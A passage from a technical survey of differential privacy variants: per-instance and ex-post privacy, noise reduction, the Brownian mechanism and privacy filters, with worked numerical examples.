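Publishing the bound safely doesn't make it a guarantee. Redberg and colleagues point out that the algorithm's worst-case epsilon doesn't change, because the same algorithm could have run on data where the teachers disagreed. Redberg and colleagues propose a version of propose-test-release that tests the loss instead of the local sensitivity. The data holder sets a budget ε, computes a private upper bound on the dataset-specific loss and releases the model only if that bound is below the budget. If the test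 is (ε̂, δ̂)-differentially private and wrongly approves a dataset with probability at most δ′, the whole procedure satisfies (ε + ε̂, δ + δ̂ + δ′)-differential privacy on every dataset. Applied to PATE, this lets the formal guarantee benefit from the teachers' agreement, but the data holder has no model to release if the test fails.

### Notions that assume a distribution of people

PATE's analysis still takes the worst case over people, so it covers an outlier in the real dataset. Some other privacy notions relax that worst case too, by assuming that the records are random draws from a population, and their guarantees for an atypical person can be very weak.

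Suppose 999 of every 1,000 people have the value 1 and the rest have the value 100. The data holder publishes the sum of a random sample, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10. Replacing one person who has 1 with another doesn't change the sum before noise. Replacing a person who has 100 with one who has 1 shifts it by 99, almost ten standard deviations of the noise, so the output practically reveals that the person with 100 is in the sample.

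*Random differential privacy*, which Hall and colleagues proposed in 2013, requires the usual inequality to hold only with high probability over the draw of the dataset and its neighbour. In the example, the record being replaced or its replacement is a 100 in just under 0.2 per cent of draws. If the definition allows failures in 0.2 per cent of cases, the noisy sum satisfies it with an epsilon of zero, even though the person with 100 has no protection. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* adds that the definition violates the axiom of choice, which Soria-Comas and colleagues' definition satisfies.

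*On-average KL-privacy* includes rare cases in an average instead of setting them aside. Wang describes it as the expected loss when both the dataset and the person are drawn at random. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio over all outputs and the limit of the Rényi divergence as its order falls to 1. In the example, this divergence is 0 when one typical person replaces another and 49 when a typical person replaces someone with 100. The average is about 0.1, which is a reasonable measure of the population's exposure but greatly understates the loss for a person with 100.

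*Bayesian differential privacy* (Triastcyn and Faltings, 2020) is stricter about datasets because it covers every possible one and treats only the added or removed record as a random draw. The probability that the loss exceeds ε, taken over both the draw of the record and the noise, must be at most δ. A weaker variant replaces this condition with one like ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

The strength of this guarantee for a person depends on how rare their record is. If a record occurs with frequency p, the chance of a loss above ε for a person with that record can be as high as δ/p. With a δ of one in 100,000, this is about 0.001 per cent for a typical person in the example and 1 per cent for someone with the value 100. Anyone whose record has a frequency of one in 100,000 or less has no guarantee. The noisy sum above does not meet the definition at this δ, because people with the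 value 100 are a hundred times more common than the failures it allows. These figures also depend on the assumed distribution being correct. Someone from a group that it leaves out has no guarantee under any of the three notions.

*Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes *tailored differential privacy*, where the permitted loss depends on both the record and the rest of the dataset. One form of it, outlier privacy, bases the permitted loss on how much a record stands out, and can require stronger protection for the people who stand out most.

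## Per-instance differential privacy: one person in one dataset

The dataset-specific loss is still a maximum over people, so one unusual record can determine the value for everyone. The per-instance loss removes that maximum too and gives each person their own value for the actual dataset. Wang proposed it in 2017 and published it in the *Journal of Privacy and Confidentiality* in 2019. In this section, neighbouring datasets again differ by the addition or removal of one record.

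Wang asks how much privacy a particular person loses when a data holder publishes the output of a fixed algorithm, whereas data holders usually ask which epsilon to choose before they run an analysis. The algorithm need not satisfy ordinary differential privacy.

### The definition

An algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-per-instance differential privacy for a dataset D and a person z if, for every set S of possible outputs,

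Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D ± z) ∈ S] + δ

Pr[A(D ± z) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D) ∈ S] + δ

Ordinary differential privacy requires these same inequalities for every D and every z with a single ε. In per-instance differential privacy, ε is a function of the pair, ε(D, z), and its largest value over all datasets and people is the ordinary ε at the same δ. Wang fixes both the dataset and the person because the standard attacker already knows the dataset and has chosen a target, so it is natural to measure the attacker's success on that pair. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) uses a version in which an empty record replaces the person's data, so the size of the dataset doesn't change.

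The *per-instance sensitivity* of a function f is the distance between f(D) and f(D ± z). Its maximum over persons is the local sensitivity, and its maximum over datasets and persons is the global sensitivity. In practice, both are often infinite while the per-instance sensitivity is finite.

### Adding up losses for one person and for a group

The usual proofs of post-processing and composition don't rely on ε being the same for all datasets, so both properties hold for each pair separately. A person's losses from several releases therefore add up, and under advanced composition the total for k equal losses grows roughly with √k. The data holder must still know the losses in advance, because Feldman and Zrnic's filter works only with individual losses. If an event has a probability of at least δ/ε both with and without the person, the log ratio of the two probabilities stays between −2ε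 and 2ε, whatever side information the attacker has.

A group's per-instance loss can exceed the sum of its members' losses. Suppose the data holder publishes the maximum of the values 10, 90 and 90 with Laplace noise of scale 100. If either person with 90 leaves, the maximum is still 90, so each of them has a loss of 0. If both leave, the maximum falls to 10, so the pair has a loss of 80/100 = 0.8.

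Wang's rule adds losses along a chain of datasets. The person who leaves first has a loss of 0 in the full dataset, and the other has a loss of 0.8 in the dataset without the first. The sum, 0.8, bounds the pair's loss. The data holder therefore has to compute losses on hypothetical datasets. Ordinary differential privacy avoids this because one epsilon, here 1, holds for every dataset in the chain, so the bound for two people is 2.

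### Prediction error and leverage in linear regression

Wang's main result explains what makes a person's loss large in linear regression. Suppose four records give people's years of experience, x, and how much more they earn than a beginner, y, in thousands of euros a year. The data are (2, 4), (4, 3), (4, 4) and (8, 3). The data holder fits a line through the origin, y = bx, and publishes its slope b with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.4. Least squares, which minimises the sum of squared prediction errors, gives

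b = Σxy / Σx² = 60/100 = 0.6

Now let someone with the record (x, y) join a dataset that has slope b and sum of squares S. The old numerator was bS, so the new slope is (bS + xy)/(S + x²). Subtracting b leaves the change in the slope:

x(y − bx) / (S + x²)

The factor y − bx is the *leave-one-out prediction error*, the error that a line fitted to everyone else makes on this person. The other ingredient is *leverage*, here x²/(S + x²), which is the person's share of the total sum of squares. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how unusual the person's features are. In these terms, the change in the slope is

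prediction error × √leverage / √(S + x²)

The last factor is the same for all four people, because the total sum of squares is always 100. The table gives the results, with Rényi losses of order 2.

| Record | Slope without this person | Prediction error | Leverage | Change in slope | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.54 | 2.92 | 0.04 | 0.058 | 0.021 |
| (4, 3) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.029 | 0.005 |
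| (4, 4) | 0.52 | 1.90 | 0.16 | 0.076 | 0.036 |
| (8, 3) | 1.00 | −5.00 | 0.64 | −0.400 | 1.000 |

The person with eight years of experience has a loss about 200 times that of the person with the record (4, 3), because the first person has four times the leverage and the line fitted to the others predicts their pay badly. Neither leverage nor prediction error determines the loss on its own. For example, the record (2, 4) has four times the prediction error of (4, 3) but a quarter of the leverage, so it changes the slope about twice as much.

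An outlier loses less privacy when other records resemble it. If the data contained ten copies of each record, the slope would still be 0.6, but removing one person with (8, 3) would change it by only 0.015. With the same noise, that person's privacy loss would fall from 1 to about 0.0015.

The worst-case epsilon in this example is infinite. A person who is alone in the data with x = 0.01 and y = 3 gives a slope of 300, and a smaller x gives an even steeper line. The individual losses are infinite too. Adding the record (4, 3) to a dataset that contains only that person would lower the slope from 300 to 0.75. Wang compares per-instance sensitivity with Cummings and Durfee's individual sensitivity, which can be infinite for every person in a regression even when all the per-instance sensitivities are finite.

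With several features, the sum of squares becomes a matrix, XᵀX, and the person's leverage becomes xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. Suppose the data holder adds Gaussian noise with covariance (XᵀX)⁻¹/γ, where a larger γ means less noise, and for the moment treat that covariance as fixed in advance. For losses below 1, a person's loss is then at most

ε(D, z) = |prediction error| · √(γ · leverage · 2 log(1.25/δ))

This ε is proportional to the prediction error, while the Rényi losses in the table are proportional to the square of that error. The leverages of everyone in the data add up to the number of coefficients, d (the four in the table add up to 1). The average leverage among n people is therefore d/n, so an average person's loss shrinks as the dataset grows.

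The same reasoning extends to any model that minimises a smooth total loss. When a person joins, the fitted model moves by the gradient of that person's loss times the inverse curvature of the total loss. This covers linear and kernel models and some neural networks with smooth activation functions, if training has reached a stationary point. Models trained by noisy gradient steps need a different analysis, which a later section describes.

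Privacy loss also depends on the shape of the noise. Equal noise in every direction is the standard choice, but it gives less protection to people whose features lie in a direction in which the data vary little. Wang calls noise with covariance proportional to (XᵀX)⁻² "democratic", because people whose features have the same length then get the same protection for a given prediction error. Noise with covariance proportional to (XᵀX)⁻¹ has the same shape as the ordinary statistical uncertainty in the coefficients, which keeps standard tests simple. These last two covariances depend on the data, so they change slightly when a person leaves, and even someone whom the model predicts perfectly can have a small privacy loss from their leverage alone.

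### How much smaller the losses were in simulations

Wang simulated data from a linear model with Gaussian errors, scaled each person's feature vector to length 1 and clipped the outcomes to between −1 and 1. The algorithm fitted a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero, and added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4 to each coefficient. With δ at one in a million, the privacy losses of people in the dataset were more than ten times smaller than the worst-case epsilon, and the largest loss for any possible person, in the dataset or not, was about six times smaller.

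These ratios come from favourable data, since a linear Gaussian model produces few outliers. The noise was also far too large for the release to be useful. Because each person's features have length 1, the noise adds an error with standard deviation 4 to every prediction, while the outcomes lie between −1 and 1. The ratio would be the same with less noise as long as the simple Gaussian formula applies, but the simulation doesn't show that a release can have both small privacy losses and good predictions.

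In two further simulations, the average per-instance loss was several orders of magnitude below the worst case. In one of them, Wang plotted the losses against prediction accuracy for an algorithm that draws the coefficients from a probability distribution around the least-squares solution. Part of the gap in that simulation arises because he compared per-instance losses, which allow a small δ, with a pure epsilon from an older and looser analysis.

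### Averages of per-instance losses and generalisation

If the dataset, the person or both are drawn at random, the loss ε(D, z) is a random variable. Wang proposes using its moments, such as the mean and variance, to describe an algorithm's effect on many people. The data holder can fix the dataset and draw the person at random, either from its members or from a wider population. The holder can also fix the person and vary the dataset.

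In the pay example, the four people's losses have a mean of 0.27 and a median of 0.03. Both are far below the loss of 1 for one person, who accounts for nearly all of the mean. Social networks are a more extreme case. Wang's *Per-instance Differential Privacy (on graphs)* suggests, as an illustration and not a measurement, that 99.9 per cent of Twitter users might have a loss of 0.1 in an analysis where Justin Bieber's is large.

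The averages are also linked to *generalisation*, which means that a model does about as well on new people as on the people it was trained on. Take a model trained on a dataset that includes some person, and another trained on the same data with a stranger in that person's place. Each dataset is one record away from the dataset without either of them. The probability of any outcome can therefore differ between the two models by at most a factor of e raised to the sum of the two people's losses. So the first model can't do much better on its own member than the second model does. When δ is zero and prediction losses lie between 0 and 1, the average gap between performance on training data and on new data is at most

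E_D [ (E_z e^ε(D, z))² ] − 1

If everyone has a privacy loss of 0.01, the gap is at most about 0.02. If one person in a hundred instead has a loss of 3, the mean loss is only 0.04, but the bound on the gap rises to 0.44 because the exponential weights large losses heavily. So a low average loss does not guarantee good generalisation.

Wang extends the bound to a model that is trained on one population and used on another. His example is a model trained on genetic data mostly from white men and used by doctors for Asian patients. The bound then involves the losses that people from both populations would have, and it compares performance on the new population with a training error reweighted to match that population.

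### Turning the analysis into an ordinary guarantee

The algorithm that draws coefficients at random is called *one posterior sample*, or OPS. The draw is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise to the least-squares coefficients, with covariance (XᵀX)⁻¹/γ, or a similar covariance when there is a ridge penalty. With a fixed worst-case epsilon, this noise remains a substantial fraction of the ordinary sampling error however many people are in the data. The worst case is an artificial dataset whose outcomes line up with the direction in which the features vary least, which makes the coefficients very large.

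Wang argues that a statistician who has spent two years collecting data shouldn't have to add noise for a pathological case unrelated to that data. If the actual data are well behaved, everyone in the population has a small privacy loss even with little noise. He says this guarantee is as powerful as ordinary differential privacy once the data are collected. That claim is too strong if the statistician sets the noise after looking at the data, because the choice of noise then reveals something about the data, as in Protivash and colleagues' attack. Wang also warns against calibrating noise to per-instance losses.

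His algorithm AdaOPS avoids this problem by making its choices from private estimates. It uses the per-instance analysis to find out which properties of the data keep everyone's loss small. In regression, the important property is how much the features vary in the direction in which they vary least, which is the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX. A large eigenvalue limits everyone's leverage and, when the outcomes are bounded, their prediction errors too. AdaOPS has three main steps:

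1. It computes the smallest eigenvalue and adds noise. One person whose features have length at most 1 can change this eigenvalue by at most 1, so a little noise is enough. It then subtracts a safety margin, so that the result is almost certainly an underestimate.
2. If the result is too small, it adds a ridge penalty to make up the difference.
3. It draws the coefficients with the amount of noise that these limits on leverage and prediction error require.

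AdaOPS satisfies ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy on every dataset because the penalty corrects for badly behaved data. On well-behaved data, its variance exceeds the lowest possible for an unbiased estimate by a fraction of order 1/(nε²), ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of coefficients. This excess becomes negligible in large datasets.

The 2017 version required the analyst to specify how uneven the variation in the features could be. *Revisiting differentially private linear regression* (Wang, 2018) removed this requirement by also releasing a noisy bound on the size of the coefficients and choosing the penalty to minimise an estimate of the error. If the data holder in the pay example divides everyone's experience by a public maximum of eight years, the sum of squares is about 1.6. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first step adds noise with a standard deviation of about 16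 and subtracts 62, so the estimated sum of squares is almost always 0. AdaOPS would then add a heavy penalty and pull the slope towards zero. With 40,000 people in the same proportions, the sum of squares would be about 15,600, and the noise and margin would hardly matter.

Wang tested AdaOPS and a simpler algorithm, AdaSSP, on 36 public regression datasets. AdaSSP adds noise directly to XᵀX and Xᵀy and chooses its penalty in a similar way to AdaOPS. Both predicted better than existing private methods on nearly all the datasets. AdaSSP has slightly stronger accuracy guarantees, and its privacy proof just composes three ordinary noisy releases, without the per-instance analysis that led to AdaOPS.

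Leverage and prediction error have remained central to private regression. *Insufficient Statistics Perturbation* (Brown, Hayase and colleagues, 2024) gives an ordinary differentially private algorithm that is accurate whenever no record has high leverage or a large prediction error. The algorithm reduces the weight of outlying records, tests privately whether the data are close enough to an outlier-free dataset, and returns no estimate if they aren't. On data without outliers, it publishes the least-squares solution with a little Gaussian noise. It needs a number of records proportional to the number of coefficients d, whereas methods like AdaSSP need about d^1.5, and it doesn't limit the size of the features or outcomes.

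Redberg and colleagues generalized Wang's conversion using the version of propose-test-release described earlier, which tests the loss itself. The data holder still has to propose a good noise level. It can try many levels at random and keep the best result, and the total epsilon is about three times that of a single try, however many levels it considers.

### Do people outside the dataset need protection?

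In Wang's simulation, the losses were smaller for people in the dataset than for all possible people. He considers it debatable whether people outside the dataset matter as much as those in it, since someone who doesn't want to take part will refuse the data-use agreement. The collector then never gets their data and has no legal duty to protect them.

Wang gives the example of a government that decides on funding for a township from its average household income. The census bureau adds Laplace noise to the average, at a level chosen without looking at the data. The richest person on earth may earn more than the whole township, so the published average makes it obvious that this person doesn't live there. Wang doubts that the person would consider this a breach of privacy.

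Suppose the township has 1,000 households with an average income of 50,000 dollars, and the noise has a scale of 1,000. A household with an income of 100,000 changes the average by about 50 dollars, so its loss is 0.05. If someone with an income of a billion dollars moved in, the average would rise to about 1.05 million. That person's loss would be about 1,000, which is effectively no protection.

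Several other works support Wang's view of outsiders. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) holds that a release doesn't violate the privacy of someone who isn't in the data and is independent of everyone who is. Such a person may still be harmed, as the smoker in Su's example could be. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) likewise doesn't count inferring a non-member's attributes as a privacy compromise. Ordinary differential privacy also allows such inferences. In the township example, however, the attacker learns whether the person is in the data, which differential privacy does limit. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that even this protection is often unnecessary, for instance when the data cover a whole population and everyone already knows who is in it.

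But absence can be sensitive. If a company publishes statistics about employees who passed a drug test, evidence that an employee is missing from the data suggests that they failed. *One-sided Differential Privacy* (2017) describes *exclusion attacks*, in which an attacker learns something about a sensitive record because a release leaves it out. An algorithm that publishes every non-sensitive record truthfully is open to this attack, since anyone missing from the release must have a sensitive record. *Membership privacy* (2013) separately defines *negative membership privacy*, which prevents a release from revealing that someone is absent.

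A more basic objection is that an algorithm that protects members in every dataset must also protect outsiders, because every pair of neighbouring datasets has one that includes the person and one that doesn't. The published average reveals that the richest person doesn't live in the township only because it would be very different if they did. If they moved there, the same algorithm would reveal their presence just as clearly.

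*Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes positive membership privacy, a one-sided notion that limits only how much an attacker's belief that someone is in the dataset can rise. An average near 50,000 would be harmless under this notion. The algorithm would still fail, because the limit also applies to averages near 1.05 million, which would make the attacker almost certain that the richest person was in the dataset.

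Leaving outsiders out is therefore reasonable for measuring what a finished release revealed about the people in the dataset. It is a poor basis for choosing the noise, because the next dataset might include a person who was left out. Wang's point about refusal also doesn't fit his own example well. The richest person is missing from the township's data because they live elsewhere, not because they declined to take part.

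### A tool for analysis

Wang intends per-instance differential privacy as a tool for understanding how an algorithm's privacy loss varies and for designing algorithms with ordinary differential privacy guarantees, such as AdaOPS. He states that it is not a replacement for differential privacy. The per-instance losses themselves contain private information, a problem covered in a later section.

The pay example shows why a person can't treat their per-instance loss as a guarantee. The loss for the record (4, 3) is 0.005 when all four people are in the data. If the person with (8, 3) withdraws before the release, the slope becomes 1, and removing (4, 3) would raise it to 1.2. The loss for (4, 3) is then 0.25, about fifty times as high, although that record and the noise haven't changed.

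## Ex-post privacy: losses for the output that was released

Per-instance losses depend on the real data, so only the data holder can calculate them. An *ex-post loss* depends on the released output and is the worst case over datasets and people, so anyone who knows the algorithm and sees the output can calculate it.

*Accuracy First* (Ligett, Neel and colleagues, 2017) introduced ex-post privacy for analysts who need a certain accuracy. A hospital, for example, may need a patient count that is within 10 per cent of the true number. Under ordinary differential privacy, it must choose epsilon before it finds out whether the count is usable, whereas an ex-post guarantee lets it fix the accuracy first and learn the privacy loss afterwards.

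An analyst can choose epsilon in advance from an accuracy target by taking a theorem that bounds the algorithm's error and solving for epsilon. Such theorems cover the worst possible data, so the resulting epsilon is usually far larger than the real data require. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* recommends planning the analysis as if nobody had collected the data yet, using plausible values for quantities such as the spread of the data. This planning reveals nothing about the data and fixes epsilon beforehand, but a bad guess leaves the analyst with an inaccurate result or a needlessly large epsilon.

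### The definition

For an algorithm A and an output o, the ex-post loss is

Loss(o) = max over neighbouring D and D′ of log ( Pr[A(D) = o] / Pr[A(D′) = o] )

Let E be a function of the output, fixed in advance. An algorithm satisfies *ex-post differential privacy* with bound E if Loss(o) is at most E(o) for every output o. Seeing o can then change an attacker's odds that any particular person is in the data by at most a factor of e^E(o). If E never exceeds ε, the algorithm satisfies ordinary ε-differential privacy. Ligett and colleagues define neighbours by replacing a record, but the methods below work with either convention.

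Suppose the data holder in the running example publishes the maximum with Laplace noise of scale 100, which gives an ordinary epsilon of 1. If the output is 90, the worst pair of neighbouring datasets has maxima of 90 and 0, and the ex-post loss is 0.9. The loss is lowest, at 0.5, when the output is 50. It is 1 when the output is at most 0 or at least 100.

A single release with fixed noise therefore saves at most half of ε. The savings can be much larger when the algorithm's later steps depend on its earlier outputs. If an analyst repeats an ε′-private computation until the result meets some condition, no finite ε bounds the privacy loss in advance. But Ligett and colleagues point out that if the analyst stops after k rounds, the ex-post loss is at most kε′.

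The data holder can announce E(o), since it depends only on the published output. If the bound also depends on the input, as in the "data-dependent ex-post" definition in *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025), publishing it could reveal something about the data.

### Doubling epsilon until the answer is good enough

A simple way to reach an accuracy target is to start with a small epsilon and double it after every failure. Suppose the hospital publishes its count with an epsilon of 0.1, which means Laplace noise of scale 10. The count is too noisy, so the hospital tries again with fresh noise at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the last count is accurate enough. The total privacy loss is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.5, almost twice the 0.8 for the last count alone.

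If an epsilon of 0.41 would have been enough, the hospital's total privacy loss is 3.7 times what was necessary. This ratio can be at most 4. If the hospital multiplies epsilon by r each time, it can overshoot by a factor of up to r, and the earlier tries raise the total by a further factor of up to r/(r − 1). The product, r²/(r − 1), is smallest at r = 2, so doubling is the best fixed multiplier for the worst case. The privacy loss is greater if the hospital has to check each answer's accuracy against the private data.

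### Noise reduction

Doubling is wasteful because each try has independent noise, so every rejected count gives an observer new information about the true one. Ligett and colleagues avoid this with *noise reduction*, using a method by Koufogiannis, Han and Pappas that makes the noise in successive answers correlated. For the same four levels, the hospital prepares the counts in secret, from the sharpest to the noisiest:

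1. It adds Laplace noise of scale 1.25 to the true count. This is the version for an epsilon of 0.8.
2. With probability (0.4/0.8)² = 1/4, it uses the same number as the version for 0.4. Otherwise, it adds more Laplace noise, of scale 2.5, to that number.
3. It makes the version for 0.2 from the version for 0.4 in the same way, with noise of scale 5, and then the version for 0.1 with noise of scale 10.

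The hospital then shows the analyst these versions in the opposite order and stops when one is accurate enough.

Each version, taken alone, has exactly the Laplace noise that its epsilon requires. In the version at epsilon 0.4, for example, the first draw has a variance of 2 × 1.25², or 3.125. With probability 3/4, the hospital adds the second draw, which has a variance of 12.5, so it contributes 9.375 on average. The total is 12.5, the variance of the required Laplace noise of scale 2.5.

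If the analyst stops at 0.4, they have seen three versions. The hospital made the two noisier ones by adding random noise to the third, without going back to the true count. Releasing them is post-processing and adds no privacy loss, so the total loss is 0.4 instead of 0.7. The version for 0.8 stays secret. Because the noisier versions add no loss, the hospital can also use many closely spaced levels to avoid overshooting the loss the analyst needs.

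This accounting assumes that the analyst can judge accuracy from the published number and the known noise level. An analyst who trains a model usually must measure its error on the private data, and the decision to stop then reveals something about those data. Ligett and colleagues handle this with an existing algorithm, AboveThreshold. It adds noise once to the accuracy target and separately to each model's measured accuracy, and it reveals only which model passed first. Its privacy loss is fixed however many models it tests, although keeping mistakes rare with more models requires setting that loss higher. The total ex-post loss is this fixed loss plus the epsilon of the model that passed.

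They tested the method on two tasks with 100,000 records each. A ridge regression predicted the popularity of Twitter posts from 77 features, and a logistic regression separated malicious network events from harmless ones. The table compares noise reduction with doubling on the Twitter task, averaged over 80 runs. The "allowed error" is how much worse the model may be than the best possible one.

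| Allowed error | Epsilon with noise reduction | Epsilon with doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| 0.075 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Ligett and colleagues report the losses as factors in an attacker's odds, which makes the differences look larger. At an allowed error of 0.05, the factor is 10 with noise reduction and 495 with doubling. Solving error theorems for epsilon did much worse than either method. Most of the loss under noise reduction came from testing the models, and a smaller part came from publishing them.

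These figures are somewhat too low because they don't account for how the records were scaled. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Brownian Noise Reduction* that Ligett and colleagues scaled the records by the largest norm in the real data, which isn't private.

### Brownian noise and the moment of stopping

Whitehouse and colleagues developed a version of noise reduction that uses Gaussian noise. This matters for long outputs, such as a model's coefficients, because Laplace noise has to scale with the sum of the absolute changes in all the coordinates, which can be much larger than the Euclidean length of the change.

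The *Brownian mechanism* of Whitehouse and colleagues uses Brownian motion, a random path whose position after time t has a bell-curve distribution with variance t. The path starts at the true value. The data holder first shows the analyst a point far along the path, where the noise is large, and then moves back towards the start until the analyst is satisfied. The analyst can choose each new noise level after seeing the earlier results. The original Laplace method needs a list of levels in advance, but Whitehouse and colleagues also removed that restriction.

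*Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (Räisä, Koskela and Honkela, 2025) showed that the Brownian mechanism is equivalent to a simpler procedure, in which the data holder publishes the value several times with fresh Gaussian noise and the analyst takes a weighted average that gives the less noisy values more weight. Suppose the hospital publishes its count twice, each time with a noise variance of 100. The average of the two has a noise variance of 50. At order α, the Rényi loss is α/200 for each release and α/100 in total, the same as for a single release with variance 50. With Gaussian noise, repeated tries therefore waste no privacy as long as the analyst combines them. Doubling does waste privacy because it discards the earlier answers.

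The privacy loss depends on where the analyst stops. If the noise variance is then T, and one person can shift the true value by Δ, that person's loss is at most

Δ²/(2T) + (Δ/T) · W

where W is the noise in the direction of the shift, a random number with variance T. A bound that holds for a variance fixed in advance can fail here, because the analyst chooses T after seeing noisy results. Advanced composition fails for the same reason when earlier results decide when to stop.

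Whitehouse and colleagues therefore prove bounds that hold at every point on the path at once, except with probability δ. The simplest one is

Δ²/(2T) + Δb/T + Δa, where a and b are positive numbers with 2ab = log(1/δ)

The data holder chooses a and b in advance, which tunes the bound to one noise level. For a count with Δ = 1 and a δ of one in a million, tuning it to a variance of 100 gives a bound of 0.53 at that variance, the same as the standard tail bound for a variance fixed beforehand. At a variance of 25 the bound is 1.33, compared with 1.07 for the standard bound, and at 400 it is 0.33, compared with 0.26. Being able to stop anywhere in that range therefore raises the bound by at most about 25 per cent.

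In experiments on the same two tasks, with 10,000 records each, the Brownian mechanism had a lower median privacy loss than the Laplace version, and its loss varied less. The Laplace version had a long tail of runs that reached the accuracy target only at a high privacy loss. However, the Laplace bound always holds, while the Brownian bound can fail with probability δ.

Whitehouse and colleagues also reduced the privacy loss from the accuracy test. Their version of AboveThreshold reduces the noise on the accuracy target as it reduces the noise on the model, so the test's privacy loss never exceeds the model's own bound. With the Brownian mechanism, this gave a lower median privacy loss than a test with a fixed epsilon of 0.5, but the loss varied more between runs.

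### The trouble with delta

Gaussian noise needs a δ, and an (ε, δ) guarantee doesn't limit the loss from every output. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (2026) gives an example. On one dataset, an algorithm prints "a" with probability δ and "b" otherwise. On the neighbouring dataset, it always prints "b". The algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy even with ε = 0, but anyone who sees "a" knows which dataset is real, so the ex-post loss is infinite. The guarantee only makes such outputs rare. Conversely, an ex-post bound with no upper limit doesn't imply an ordinary (ε, δ) guarantee.

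Ligett and colleagues used only pure differential privacy for a related reason. When an analyst searches through many versions, each version has its own probability δ of failing, and the sum of these probabilities can cancel the savings. The bounds by Whitehouse and colleagues avoid this problem because one δ covers the whole path. Under their definition, the probability that the loss exceeds the announced bound is at most δ.

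Räisä and colleagues found a flaw in that definition. Suppose an algorithm has three possible outputs with these probabilities:

| Output | With the person | Without the person |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 | 0 |
| b | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| c | 0.59 | 0.80 |

Let the announced bound be log 2, or about 0.69, and let δ be 0.01. The loss at "b" is exactly log 2, and only "a" exceeds the bound, so the definition holds. If a single output, "x", replaces both "a" and "b", its probabilities are 0.41 and 0.20. Their ratio is 2.05, so the loss exceeds the bound in 41 per cent of runs with the person. The guarantee fails even though merging two outputs can't reveal anything new. The ordinary (ε, δ) inequality still holds for "x", because 0.41 is no more than 2 × 0.20 + 0.01. Meiser described this problem for fixed bounds in 2018, and Räisä and colleagues showed that the ex-post definition has it too.

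Räisä and colleagues propose an ex-post version of Rényi differential privacy. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, independently proposed the same notion. If P and Q are the output distributions for two neighbouring datasets and ε(o) is the bound announced with output o, it requires

E[ (P(o)/Q(o))^α · exp( −(α − 1) · ε(o) ) ] ≤ 1, with the expectation over outputs o from Q

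The formula raises the likelihood ratio at each output to the power α, discounts it by the bound announced for that output, and averages the results. This average matches the quantity M_t in Feldman and Zrnic's proof of the Rényi filter. A series of releases whose noise depends on earlier results therefore satisfies the definition, with the sum of the Rényi losses as its bound.

Räisä and colleagues proved that post-processing preserves this guarantee and that the bounds add up over several analyses. If the bound never exceeds some cap, the algorithm satisfies ordinary Rényi differential privacy at that cap. Adding log(1/δ)/(α − 1) to the bound converts it into an ex-post form of (ε, δ)-differential privacy, much as it does for ordinary Rényi differential privacy. It is still unknown whether post-processing preserves the ex-post (ε, δ) form in general.

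The new definition doesn't make the bounds worse. For the Brownian mechanism, Räisä and colleagues found that their converted bound agreed numerically with the simple bound by Whitehouse and colleagues, and conjectured that the two are equal. Setting b = (α − 1)Δ/2 in the earlier formula turns one expression into the other.

### Several analyses under one budget

*Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (Rogers, Samorodnitsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the ex-post bounds of several analyses add up, as do their deltas, and that no better rule holds for ex-post algorithms in general. It also introduced a filter that gives a series of such analyses an ordinary differential privacy guarantee. The data holder checks before each analysis that the analysis's largest possible loss fits into the remaining budget, and afterwards subtracts only the bound for the output that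 was released.

Suppose the total budget is an epsilon of 2 and each analysis can lose up to 0.8. Worst-case accounting allows two analyses. If each one stops at 0.2, the filter allows seven, because 0.8 is still available after the sixth. The whole series satisfies ordinary differential privacy with an epsilon of 2.

The data holder can run ordinary private analyses in between by giving them a separate budget and adding the two budgets together. For the Brownian mechanism, Rogers and colleagues found a better method that needs only one budget. It adds up losses on a Rényi-like scale, so the total epsilon grows much more slowly over many releases. The proof is difficult because the noise shrinks within each analysis, so the analyst follows the random path backwards, while the analyses run forwards in time. Rogers and colleagues showed that the noise divided by its variance is a martingale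 along the backward path, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. This let them combine the analyses as in other filter proofs.

They tested this on counts of how many Reddit users had used each of the most common words. The target was for every count to be within 1 per cent of the true value, with a total privacy budget of ε = 1 and δ = one in a million. The Brownian mechanism returned 152 counts on average, and about 97 per cent of them met the target. Doubling returned 109, and about 98 per cent met it. The stopping rule used only the noisy count and the noise level, so checking accuracy used no extra privacy budget. Ghazi and colleagues later built a similar filter for any algorithm with an ex-post Rényi bound.

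### Choosing model settings

Noise reduction works when the data holder computes a quantity once and adds noise at the end. DP-SGD adds noise at every training step, so each new noise level requires a new training run. Developers also try different learning rates, batch sizes and clipping thresholds, and each attempt adds to the privacy loss.

Ghazi and colleagues found a way to search through such settings and pay only for the winner, at roughly twice its price. Each candidate i is a private training procedure with its own epsilon, ε_i. The algorithm works as follows:

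1. It draws a random whole number k, starting from 0, where each value is less likely than the one before by a factor of e^(−ε′). The number ε′ is small.
2. It runs each candidate with probability e^(−ε_i · k) and skips it otherwise.
3. It publishes the best result among the candidates it ran, judged by a score that is itself private or comes from non-sensitive test data.

If the algorithm selects candidate i, the ex-post loss is at most 2ε_i + ε′, even if the algorithm also ran candidates with a much larger epsilon and rejected them.

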